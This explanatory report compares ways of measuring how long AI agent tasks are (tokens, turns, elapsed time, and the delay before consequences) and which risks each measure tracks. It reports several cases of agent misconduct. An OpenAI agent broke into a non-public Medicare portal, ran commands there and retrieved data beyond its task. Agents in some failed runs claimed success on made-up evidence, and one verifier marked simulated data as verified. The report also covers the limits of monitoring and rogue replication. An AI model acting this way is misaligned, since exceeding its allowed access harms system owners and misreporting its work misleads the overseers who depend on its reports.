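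The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on that network (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to the 20 hours mentioned above. These results are also out of date, since a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this simulation in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's later tests, and AISI's other simulation in 3 of 10.

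Larger budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with higher limits than evaluators usually set.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Tested limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
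| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect their high starting points. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large barely helped. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

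Some of the improvement came from extra guesses. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, a run counted as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it was not. In runs without feedback, success rates on most benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. A user who needs one answer and can't check it would gain less from a large budget than the table suggests.

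### What a completed task costs

Runs with a large token budget can still be cheap. Under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A run that used the full budget therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, probably because most of its input was cached.

The cost of a single run doesn't account for failed attempts. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is high when the limit on each run is so low that almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again as evaluators pay for longer runs that still fail.

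A higher success rate can require more tokens per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every failed attempt uses its full budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower limit and at least 117 million at the higher one. Many short attempts would use fewer tokens per success if failures were random, but agents often fail the same task every time.

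Ord has argued that the hourly cost of agents is rising, counting hours by how long a person would need for the same work. If so, longer horizons would partly reflect higher spending. But such estimates depend heavily on which point of the cost curve they use. A model may reach most of its horizon on a small budget and need a very large one to reach the rest. Dividing the large budget by the full horizon would then greatly overstate the hourly cost of a typical task.

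In AISI's data, the number of tokens needed grows as task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so the tokens needed per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer. However, AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so its figures leave out failures, which are more common on long tasks. The figures also compare tasks of different lengths, whereas Ord's claim is about change over time. The evidence is too weak to say whether agents' horizons have grown because users pay more for the equivalent of an hour of human work.

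Tokens may also be a small part of the total cost. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. At smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more. METR estimated this horizon for a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that is scored on training time. It put the human cost at very roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement, based partly on interviews with two contributors.

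METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was computing power for experiments, which a token count would not include. METR considers its harness inefficient, so a better one would probably lower that share.

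An expenditure horizon requires a continuous score and an estimate of what people would achieve for the same money, so it suits optimization problems better than most office work. It also exists only while agents' progress slows more quickly than people's as spending grows. If agents stay ahead at every budget, the curves of score against spending never cross and there is no horizon to report.

### Tokens as a substitute for task length

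The case for tokens is mainly practical. Nobody has to pay people to attempt the tasks, and a developer can count tokens the same way for a legal memo, a web search or a software bug. The token count is closely tied to the computing power a run needs, and a token limit stops an agent stuck in a loop. AISI's results in cybersecurity and software also show that token use rises with human completion time, although it varies a lot between tasks.

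Token counts, like turn counts, measure what an agent used, so loops and failed commands inflate them. One model may write a page of reasoning where another writes a sentence. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can have a different token count for each model.

Token counts also change as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models wrote fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. A task that took 2 million tokens last year might take 1 million now, although a person would still need the same amount of time.

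Converting tokens into money makes it easier to compare models with different prices, but prices change quickly. OpenAI has said it is reasonable to estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen 40-fold each year in recent years. At that rate, a $10 run would cost 25 cents a year later. A dollar budget therefore needs a date and a price list, and a token budget needs the model's name and a statement of which tokens count.

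### OpenAI's $2,400 a day

OpenAI's spending on its own agents illustrates that cost is a poor measure of results. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth just over $600 a day, and usage at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI. This fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

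OpenAI values this use at the list prices that outside customers pay, so the $2,400 is not what the company spends. Halving those prices would halve the figure, even if the agents did the same work. The figure would rise if agents became more verbose or researchers started more runs that failed.

At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for human labor on nanoGPT, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of work. The agents might have produced much more than that or much less. OpenAI lists agent use as an input to research and separately reports outputs, such as experiments and lines of code changed. The Rundown AI describes a survey in which the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That suggests researchers value agents highly, but it doesn't measure what the $2,400 bought.

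## The delay before consequences appear

Turns, tokens and running time measure a run only until it ends, but its consequences may come much later. An agent can delete a backup in one second, and months may pass before anyone needs that backup.

### From action to repair

The delay before consequences appear is the time between an action and its effect. It is followed by the time from the effect to its detection, and then the time from detection to repair.

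Suppose an agent tidies a company's files on 2 March and runs two commands that take a second each. One deletes a backup that looks out of date. The other fills the blanks in a sales dataset with zeros, although a blank meant a shop had not yet reported its sales.

| | Deleted backup | Altered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the command | 2 March | 2 March |
| Harm begins | 15 June: the main disk fails and no copy exists | 1 April: the company orders too little stock because of a wrong forecast |
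| Somebody notices | 15 June | 20 July |
| Repair is complete | Never | 10 August |
| Action to effect | 105 days | 30 days |
| Effect to detection | None | 110 days |
| Detection to repair | No end | 21 days |

Both commands are short by every measure of the work itself, and a person would need only seconds for either. But 161 days pass between the command that alters the dataset and the end of the repair.

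A long first interval can be an advantage because it leaves time to detect the problem before it has an effect. If the company tests its backups every week, it notices the missing one by 9 March, 14 weeks before the disk fails, and makes another. A long second interval is nearly always bad, because the harm keeps growing. If the company orders stock every week, 16 orders go wrong before anybody looks at the data.

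The intervals also depend on what counts as an effect. In the table, each interval starts when the company loses something it needs. For the person responsible for data security, losing the protection of a backup is already an effect, and that happened on 2 March.

### Whether anybody can undo it

Reversibility is separate from delay. A confidential email sent to the wrong person does damage at once, and the sender can't take it back. A file in the wrong folder also causes trouble at once, but moving it takes seconds. A mistaken payment scheduled for next month has a delayed effect, and anyone with access to the account can cancel it until the bank sends the money.

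Many actions are reversible only for a while. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, somebody has to notice a deletion within that time to restore the file. A company that checks its files every week can therefore recover from a deletion that could become permanent in a company that checks every quarter.

Returning an agent to an earlier state can't undo its outside actions and may cause the agent to repeat them. As Wang, Wen and colleagues explain, ordinary software can attach an identifier to a payment request so that a second copy of the request has no effect. But after a restart, an agent's model writes the request again from scratch. The new request may differ from the first, so the identifier may not match and the payment may go out twice.

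*Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR's researchers rated the messiness of their tasks on 16 factors, one of which is whether an agent can make irreversible mistakes. But a time horizon is still measured in human hours, and two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how much permanent damage an agent can do.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Most evidence on delay covers only delays within a run. In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues published an analysis of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions. Claude read each log in full and filled in a record with 38 fields. The most important field was the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

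In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126 steps.

The 67% is less striking given that Wang, Wen and colleagues define the symptom as the step where the agents give their wrong answer or the run ends. A fault that enters early is therefore almost automatically far from its symptom, even if an attentive reader could have spotted the fault one step later.

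In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

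In 32 of the 68 runs, the contradicting evidence was already available when the mistake occurred. The agents in those runs could have caught the mistake immediately, so the long gap came from inattention rather than a delay in the evidence.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so it repeated the same loop in another form. But a sample of failures exaggerates how rarely agents correct their errors, because many of the runs in which they did will have succeeded.

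Wang, Wen and colleagues also estimated that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring one agent doesn't change. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have found the error in 74% of runs. Nobody has re-run the agents to test these estimates.

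### How far to trust the annotations

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang, Wen and colleagues had no human annotators to compare it with directly. However, the 88 Who&When runs had older human labels marking the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude marked as the origin was the same as the decisive step in 40 runs and within one step of it in 52. It was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

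That is moderate agreement, though the two labels measure different things. Agreement was weaker on the longer runs, which matter most here and have a median of 33 steps. The labels fell within one step of each other 45% of the time on those runs, compared with 66% on the shorter ones.

The sample is skewed toward short runs. Two thirds of its Who&When runs come from a system whose median run is nine steps, and 18% of nine steps is less than two steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues also left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, which would be the most useful ones for studying long tasks.

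Some of the endings are unrelated to the agents. In 55% of the longer Who&When runs that were annotated, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written, usually after the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The "symptom" in those runs is therefore partly a software fault.

The largest limitation is that no run changed a system outside the sandbox. The study can show how long a false belief lasts inside a run, but it includes no deleted backups or altered datasets, so it provides no evidence about consequences that may appear months later.

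### When coding agents go wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a larger study with better annotations, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Failure as a Process* examined 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, covering seven models and three harnesses. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely, although both had seen the same draft.

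The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the "lock-in" after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. The median run length was 27 steps. So in a typical failure, the first visible sign came after the agent's last real chance to recover.

Zhao, Li and colleagues call the time between the error and lock-in the "fix window". Fix windows vary widely in length, so the median window is one step even though the median error and median lock-in are five steps apart. About 39% of the errors left no step for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

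In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, which was 17 steps before that message.

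This example also shows that "lock-in" is a weak claim. At step 23, the agent could presumably have copied its pages into the right folder with a command or two. Zhao, Li and colleagues explicitly define an unrecoverable error as one the agent didn't recover from, whether or not it could have.

In 26% of failed runs, the agent also claimed success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after lock-in. Someone who relied on the agent's final message would have missed the error in those runs, so detection would have come long after the run ended.

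Errors alone didn't separate the failed runs from the successful ones, since agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Agents responded to an error signal in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed runs had a response before lock-in. Part of that difference may be because successful runs have no lock-in, which gives their agents more time to respond.

All of these labels depend on hindsight. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a more direct test, restarting a coding agent from different points in a failed run and counting how often it still succeeds. In 47 failed runs of 40 to 100 steps, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. It fell within the first five steps in four runs, and at the last step in none. The agent passed the chosen tasks between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the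 result may not hold for very easy or very hard tasks. But three different methods now indicate that the mistake behind a failure tends to come in the first third of a run.

### Delay and learning

Delay makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, known as the Bio Anchors report, describes part of this problem using the term "effective horizon length". This is how much data a model must process, on average, before researchers can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", roughly the time from the model's point of view. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition.

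A long effective horizon can result from rare or noisy feedback as well as from the time an action's consequences take to play out. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), a developer needs about 390 attempts with each version to detect the improvement. If the change raises the rate only to 51%, the developer needs about 39,000 attempts with each version.

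A delay before each result multiplies the time that training takes. If each attempt shows its result after a second, 39,000 attempts in a row take 11 hours, but if each result takes a month, they take more than 3,000 years. Running all the attempts in parallel would take a month, but only if the developer can set up 39,000 separate test environments that behave like the real world for that long. Cotra expected the data needed for training to grow in proportion to the effective horizon.

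The AI Futures Project uses this idea to explain why AI systems struggled with long tasks. Companies train models mostly on tasks that are quick and easy to grade, because a model can't practice founding a company a billion times. People get some practice at long projects and need far fewer examples than models do.

Cotra's forecast for AI as capable as people centered on the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says that date no longer seems plausible, but credits Cotra with predicting the current boom. A task that takes a person 27 hours can have a very short feedback delay, since a program can score the result as soon as the agent finishes. The rapid growth of METR's horizons therefore doesn't show that long feedback delays were never much of an obstacle. Feedback is still slow for work such as choosing a research direction. MONA, the training method that rewards one step at a time,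 avoids the wait by relying on an overseer's judgment, but the overseer then has to predict the delayed effects.

### Delay and oversight

People who oversee agents face the same problem. If mistakes take 140 days to come to light, a reviewer who approves 50 actions a day will approve 7,000 before learning that the first was wrong. During that time, nothing will correct the reviewer's standard if it is too lax.

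Watching the agent in real time is of limited help. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and decide whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the locked-in cases. Telling it the task's requirements raised that to 29%, because many errors are visible only to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do. It flagged at most 9% of failures before lock-in.

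Tracing a failure back to its cause is also hardest when the cause came early. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that searches the log of a failed coding run for the step that caused the failure. The tool found the right step 54% to 57% of the time when the error was in the middle of the run, but only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. An early error leaves no visible change from good work to bad, because all the later work builds on it. An investigator who starts from a bad sales forecast in July has an even harder search, because it covers every action that any agent or person took on the data since the winter.

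### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The case shows how long it can take to detect an effect and then notify others of it.

The agent was running an internal exercise in which OpenAI's models answer research questions from published data. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal, and ran commands there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

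| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
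| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The action had its direct effect on the same day, so the delay before consequences was close to zero. Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before it told the agency. The government's late discovery therefore doesn't show that the effects were delayed.

In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had seen aggregated statistics and no individual's records, but describes the delay in reporting as utterly unacceptable. He also says the system was not compromised "in any way", which is hard to reconcile with an agent running commands and writing files on the server. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for both the access and its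 response.

The late notice also carried a risk. The agency confirmed the vulnerability in September, so anyone else who found it could apparently have exploited it all summer. For about the last month of that time, OpenAI knew about the vulnerability but the people who could repair it did not.

Detection also happened in stages. In its September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eighteen days later, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have known about the breach for weeks before it knew how far the breach went.

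OpenAI found the June Medicare breach only because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. After that breach, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing, which cover billions of runs. Noticing the Medicare breach in June would have given the company a warning before July, though it's unclear whether it would have acted. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, much as the agents in Wang, Wen and colleagues' study didn't use evidence they already had.

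### Recording delays in practice

A harness could record much of what is missing. Because it carries out every action, it could log the time and the affected system for each change the agent makes outside its own workspace. For the agent that waited for Alex Turner, the log would have only two entries. The log would be incomplete, because one script can change many systems without the harness detecting those changes.

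Each entry could also state how to undo the change and how long that remains possible. Comparing that period with the time it usually takes to detect a mistake would show which changes need approval in advance. If a company typically takes 54 days to find a mistake, files kept in a recycling bin for 30 days will usually be gone by then.

Time to detection is the hardest of these to measure because undiscovered errors have no detection date. Incident records leave these errors out, which makes detection look faster than it is. A company could get a more accurate estimate by planting harmless errors and recording when each one is reported. Suppose it plants 100, and its staff find 30 within 30 days and another 10 by day 90. The 40 errors they found took at most 45 days to detect on average, but the other 60 went undetected for more than 90 days.

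Benchmarks can cover a small part of this. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on software whose features change over several stages, and tracks whether the agent overlooked errors from earlier stages, noticed them but left them alone, or fixed them. Because the stages follow one another within a test, it can measure attention to old errors but not the effect of months of delay.

Delays are rarely recorded, mainly because most records end when the run ends. A benchmark scores the final state and then resets the environment, so later effects never occur. Outside benchmarks, Wang, Wen and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which external effects an agent has already caused. The people who eventually notice a problem usually work somewhere else and can't see the agent's log, as happened at Services Australia. Even if they suspect an agent, someone has to match a fault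 found in September to one run among billions in June.

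## The same tasks under different measures

Deleting a backup is the shortest of the six tasks below by almost every measure, but the longest by one. Entries marked (m) are measured. The rest are illustrative values that seem plausible for a current agent.

| Task | Human time | Work (operations) | Serial depth (turns) | Planning depth (steps) | Elapsed time | Tokens | Delay before consequences |
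|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand one-hour mathematics problems | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 1 | Several | 10 minutes with 1,000 agents, a week with one | 60 million | None |
| A deep debugging chain | 5 hours | 315 (m) | 40 (m) | 1 or 2 | 13 minutes (m) | 1.8 million | None |
| A week of waiting for one email | 5 minutes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 days | 10,000 | None |
| A simulated shop run for a year | 12 hours | 1,000 | 365 | About 7 | 2 hours | Over 20 million (m) | Days, on the simulation's clock |
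| A parallel mathematical search | Undefined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 88 hours (m) | Trillions | None |
| A one-line deletion of a backup | 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 seconds | 5,000 | 105 days |

The debugging row describes a typical task from the deep set that Huang and colleagues built. Its token count assumes that the conversation grows evenly to the 67,000 tokens they report and that the harness resends the conversation so far on each of about 53 turns. The shop task is Vending-Bench, and its token count comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues.

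OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search has no human completion time because nobody had solved the problem. *Peppy* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the search's token use. It reports that AI workers analyzing how fast optimization algorithms converge used 378 million tokens in 24.5 hours of combined running time. The search used at most 880,000 agent-hours, which would take about 14 trillion tokens at that rate.

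### How the order reverses

The thousand mathematics problems have the longest human time of any task that has a value on that measure, but they tie with the backup for the lowest serial depth because no problem depends on another.

The shop needs about as many operations as the mathematics problems but has a serial depth of 365, because the agent has to see one day's sales before it can decide what to order the next day.

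The debugging chain is deep but needs little planning, since the agent can't foresee the faults. A long chain can also need no planning when every step is fixed in advance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint for data, through 196 tool calls in a set order. Each call was simple, but the model had to carry the exact result forward every time.

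The email task moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when tasks are measured by elapsed time. The agent needs only two turns, one to set up the wait and one to respond, and spends the rest of the week waiting. Even human time is ambiguous for this task. The table counts five minutes of attention, but it would show a week if it included the time until the email arrived.

The email task drops again in the token column, but only if the agent uses an event trigger. An agent that checked every ten minutes would make 1,008 checks in a week. If each check added 1,000 tokens and the harness resent the full history, the agent would read about 509 million tokens, more than in the mathematics problems and probably more than in the shop task. The harness would have to shorten the conversation long before the agent reached that total.

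The backup moves from last place to first in the final column, because the other measures stop when the command finishes.

The shop task is longer than the debugging chain in every column, but that doesn't make it harder. Each decision in the shop is simple, while one unfamiliar error can end the debugging run.

### From turns to elapsed time

For a single agent, an approximate conversion is

elapsed time ≈ serial turns × (generation time + tool time) + waiting

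Serial turns here are the turns the run takes in sequence, including wasted ones. If several agents work at once, only the longest chain of turns counts.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed agents that operate a desktop computer. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56 turns and 492 seconds per task, or 8.8 seconds per turn. The software typically takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, which leaves about 6.3 seconds for the model. With more reasoning, the same model averaged 32.5 turns. If the time per turn stayed the same and there was no separate waiting, the formula gives

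32.5 × (6.3 + 2.5) + 0 = 286 seconds

The measured time was 268 seconds, so the estimate is about 7% too high. On the same tasks, the model wrote 2.6 times as many tokens with more reasoning but finished in just over half the time, because it made fewer failed attempts.

For the email, suppose each turn takes ten seconds to generate and two seconds to carry out. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the total is

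2 × (10 + 2) + 604,800 = 604,824 seconds

A model that generated text ten times as fast would save 18 seconds in a week.

The terms of the formula can affect one another. Aggarwal and colleagues also built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the delay between action and screenshot to less than 30 milliseconds. The faster connection could make agents slower overall, because they sometimes saw the screen before it had changed. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, got a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

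The time per turn also varies between models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 100 software changes to make. The times below include grading, and the last column is the median time divided by the median number of turns.

| Model | Median turns | Median time | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 36 minutes | 65 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 73 | 69 minutes | 57 seconds |
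| Claude Fable 5.1 | 127 | 56 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 137 | 100 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 160 | 80 minutes | 30 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 160 | 51 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 166 | 40 minutes | 14 seconds |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash took about the same time, although Gemini used five times as many turns. A conversion between turns and time that works for one model can therefore be off by a factor of four or more for another.

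### Correlations on shared data

Several datasets record more than one measure for the same tasks. METR has published the runs behind both of its task suites, and Zhao counts 41,629 runs for one and 24,008 for the other. The suites share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

*AgentTime* (2026) compared running time with the number of visible events in the log, using 200 runs in each of two coding harnesses. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, which experts had already sorted by how long a professional developer would need. The tasks in *Interlock* come with outcome criteria, or conditions the result has to meet, which are a rough proxy for work.

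| Measures compared | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human time (logarithm) and average success rate | Kwa and colleagues, METR's first task suite | −0.91 |
| Visible events and elapsed time, Claude Code | *AgentTime*, 200 runs | 0.91 |
| Visible events and elapsed time, Codex | *AgentTime*, 200 runs | 0.52 |
| Outcome criteria and turns | *Interlock*, 3,278 tasks | 0.36 |
| Outcome criteria and tokens | *Interlock*, 3,278 tasks | 0.34 |
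| Human time band and tokens | Bai and colleagues, 500 tasks | 0.32 |
| Median turns and median time, across models | Vrdoljak and colleagues, 7 models | 0.09 |

The first figure is the square root of the published R² of 0.83, with a minus sign because success falls as tasks get longer. The last is a rank correlation calculated from the seven medians above. Seven values can show at most that the relationship isn't strong. Bai and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is usually closer to zero than the others on the same data.

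How long a task takes humans predicts well whether an agent succeeds in METR's data, partly because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Over the narrower range of 2 to 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relationship.

The narrow range of task lengths probably also explains much of the weak link between human time and tokens in Bai and colleagues' data. Only three of the 500 issues were estimated to take more than four hours, and the estimates come in broad bands. Of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the issues rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average one rated at under 15 minutes. AISI found a much clearer rise in tokens over a wider range of task lengths. Token use can therefore distinguish a five-minute task from a ten-hour one, but it is a poor guide to which of two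 ordinary bug fixes would take a person longer.

Token use varies even between runs of the same task. When the same model attempted the same issue four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. In the runs that used more tokens, the model repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and these runs were not reliably more accurate.

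The harness also affects how many tokens an agent uses. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) tests agents on machine learning research code. Under a six-hour limit, a Claude agent averaged 9.0 million tokens with one harness and 1.1 million with another. Under a twelve-hour limit, the first harness's average fell to 2.9 million because the agent stopped after less than an hour on average.

An agent that takes several actions in each turn can use many tokens but few turns. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 worked this way and used more tokens than any other agent, but took among the fewest turns, about 103 per task. Cutting tokens can also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

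Rankings of models by tokens and by time can be closely correlated on one set of questions and only weakly correlated on another, even when the models use no tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by reasoning efficiency, measured first in tokens and then in seconds. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on logical proofs but 0.27 on school mathematics problems.

The six existing collections that Huang and colleagues audited for depth also have figures for work, time and tokens. Ranking the collections by their typical values gives nearly the same order for minutes as for tokens (a rank correlation of 0.89), but slightly opposite orders for work and turns (−0.35). The tasks in TerminalWorld-Verified, for example, have the least work but take the most turns. Six collections are too few for a precise figure, but the disagreement isn't just due to how Huang and colleagues counted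 work, since counting the reference solutions in lines, tokens or characters ranks the tasks almost identically (correlations of at least 0.97).

None of these measures of effort is a good substitute for measuring success. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' data, the correlation between turns and score was between −0.15 and 0.17 within each model. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested nine agents on open research problems, found that an agent did no better on the problems where it worked longer or took more steps.

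### What holds the measures together

On most software benchmarks, one agent works alone in a container where commands usually finish within seconds. Tasks that take a person longer tend to need more turns, and each turn adds tokens and time. Human time, turns, tokens and the agent's running time therefore tend to rise together, but they may not if the agent works with others or its commands take longer.

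A faster model reduces elapsed time without changing the task. In Huang and colleagues' deep set, a typical run took about 17 seconds per turn. Suppose 12 of those seconds went to generating text and 5 to running tools. A 45-turn run would take 12 minutes 45 seconds, or 4 minutes 39 seconds if the model generated text ten times as fast. Tools would account for 81% of the faster run, up from 29%, so its elapsed time would depend mainly on them.

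The ratio of agent time to human time also varies. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, experts needed 39 hours for the whole set, while models took 7 to 26. The models were much less successful, so part of their apparent speed may come from stopping early.

Running agents in parallel can change elapsed time and token use by very different amounts. A thousand agents finish the mathematics problems about a thousand times as fast as one agent but use roughly the same number of tokens. On the debugging chain, ten agents trying different fixes could use ten times as many tokens as one agent and still need nearly as many turns in sequence. So when tasks use different numbers of agents, a longer run may use fewer tokens.

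Slow surroundings have the opposite effect. If every turn of the debugging chain started a one-hour experiment, the 45 turns would take 45 hours and 9 minutes, and the faster model would save only 8 minutes. If the agent had to wait a day for a colleague's reply after every turn, the run would take about a month and a half. In both cases, the agent would still need 45 turns and about the same number of tokens, provided it didn't keep checking for the result.

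None of these correlations include planning depth or delay before consequences. The datasets don't record planning depth. The delay is effectively zero for every benchmark task, and a correlation can't be calculated for a measure that doesn't vary.

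## Which measure tracks which risk

A measure of task length helps with safety only if it rises when a risk rises, and no single measure does that for every risk. The table lists the measure that best tracks each of four risks.

| Risk | Most useful measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent becomes capable of dangerous projects | Human completion time at a stated success rate | Messy conditions and tasks that call for judgment |
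| Accidents during ordinary use | Number of irreversible actions, together with the time it takes to notice a mistake | How much harm each action can do |
| Work outruns human review | Hours of review needed per hour available | Mistakes that reviewers miss |
| Agents hide sustained misbehavior | Size and duration of a group of runs that share information | Channels that nobody has found |

### Capability for dangerous projects

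Automating AI research would take skilled people months or years, so an agent that usually fails at tasks that take a person a day probably can't do it alone. Human completion time is the only measure here that relates an agent's ability to the size of such a project. Horizons have also followed a fairly steady trend, so an evaluator can estimate the horizon a developer's agents might have in six months.

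METR made this kind of estimate in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without people and avoid being shut down.

The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give horizons below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for catastrophic risk from either danger.

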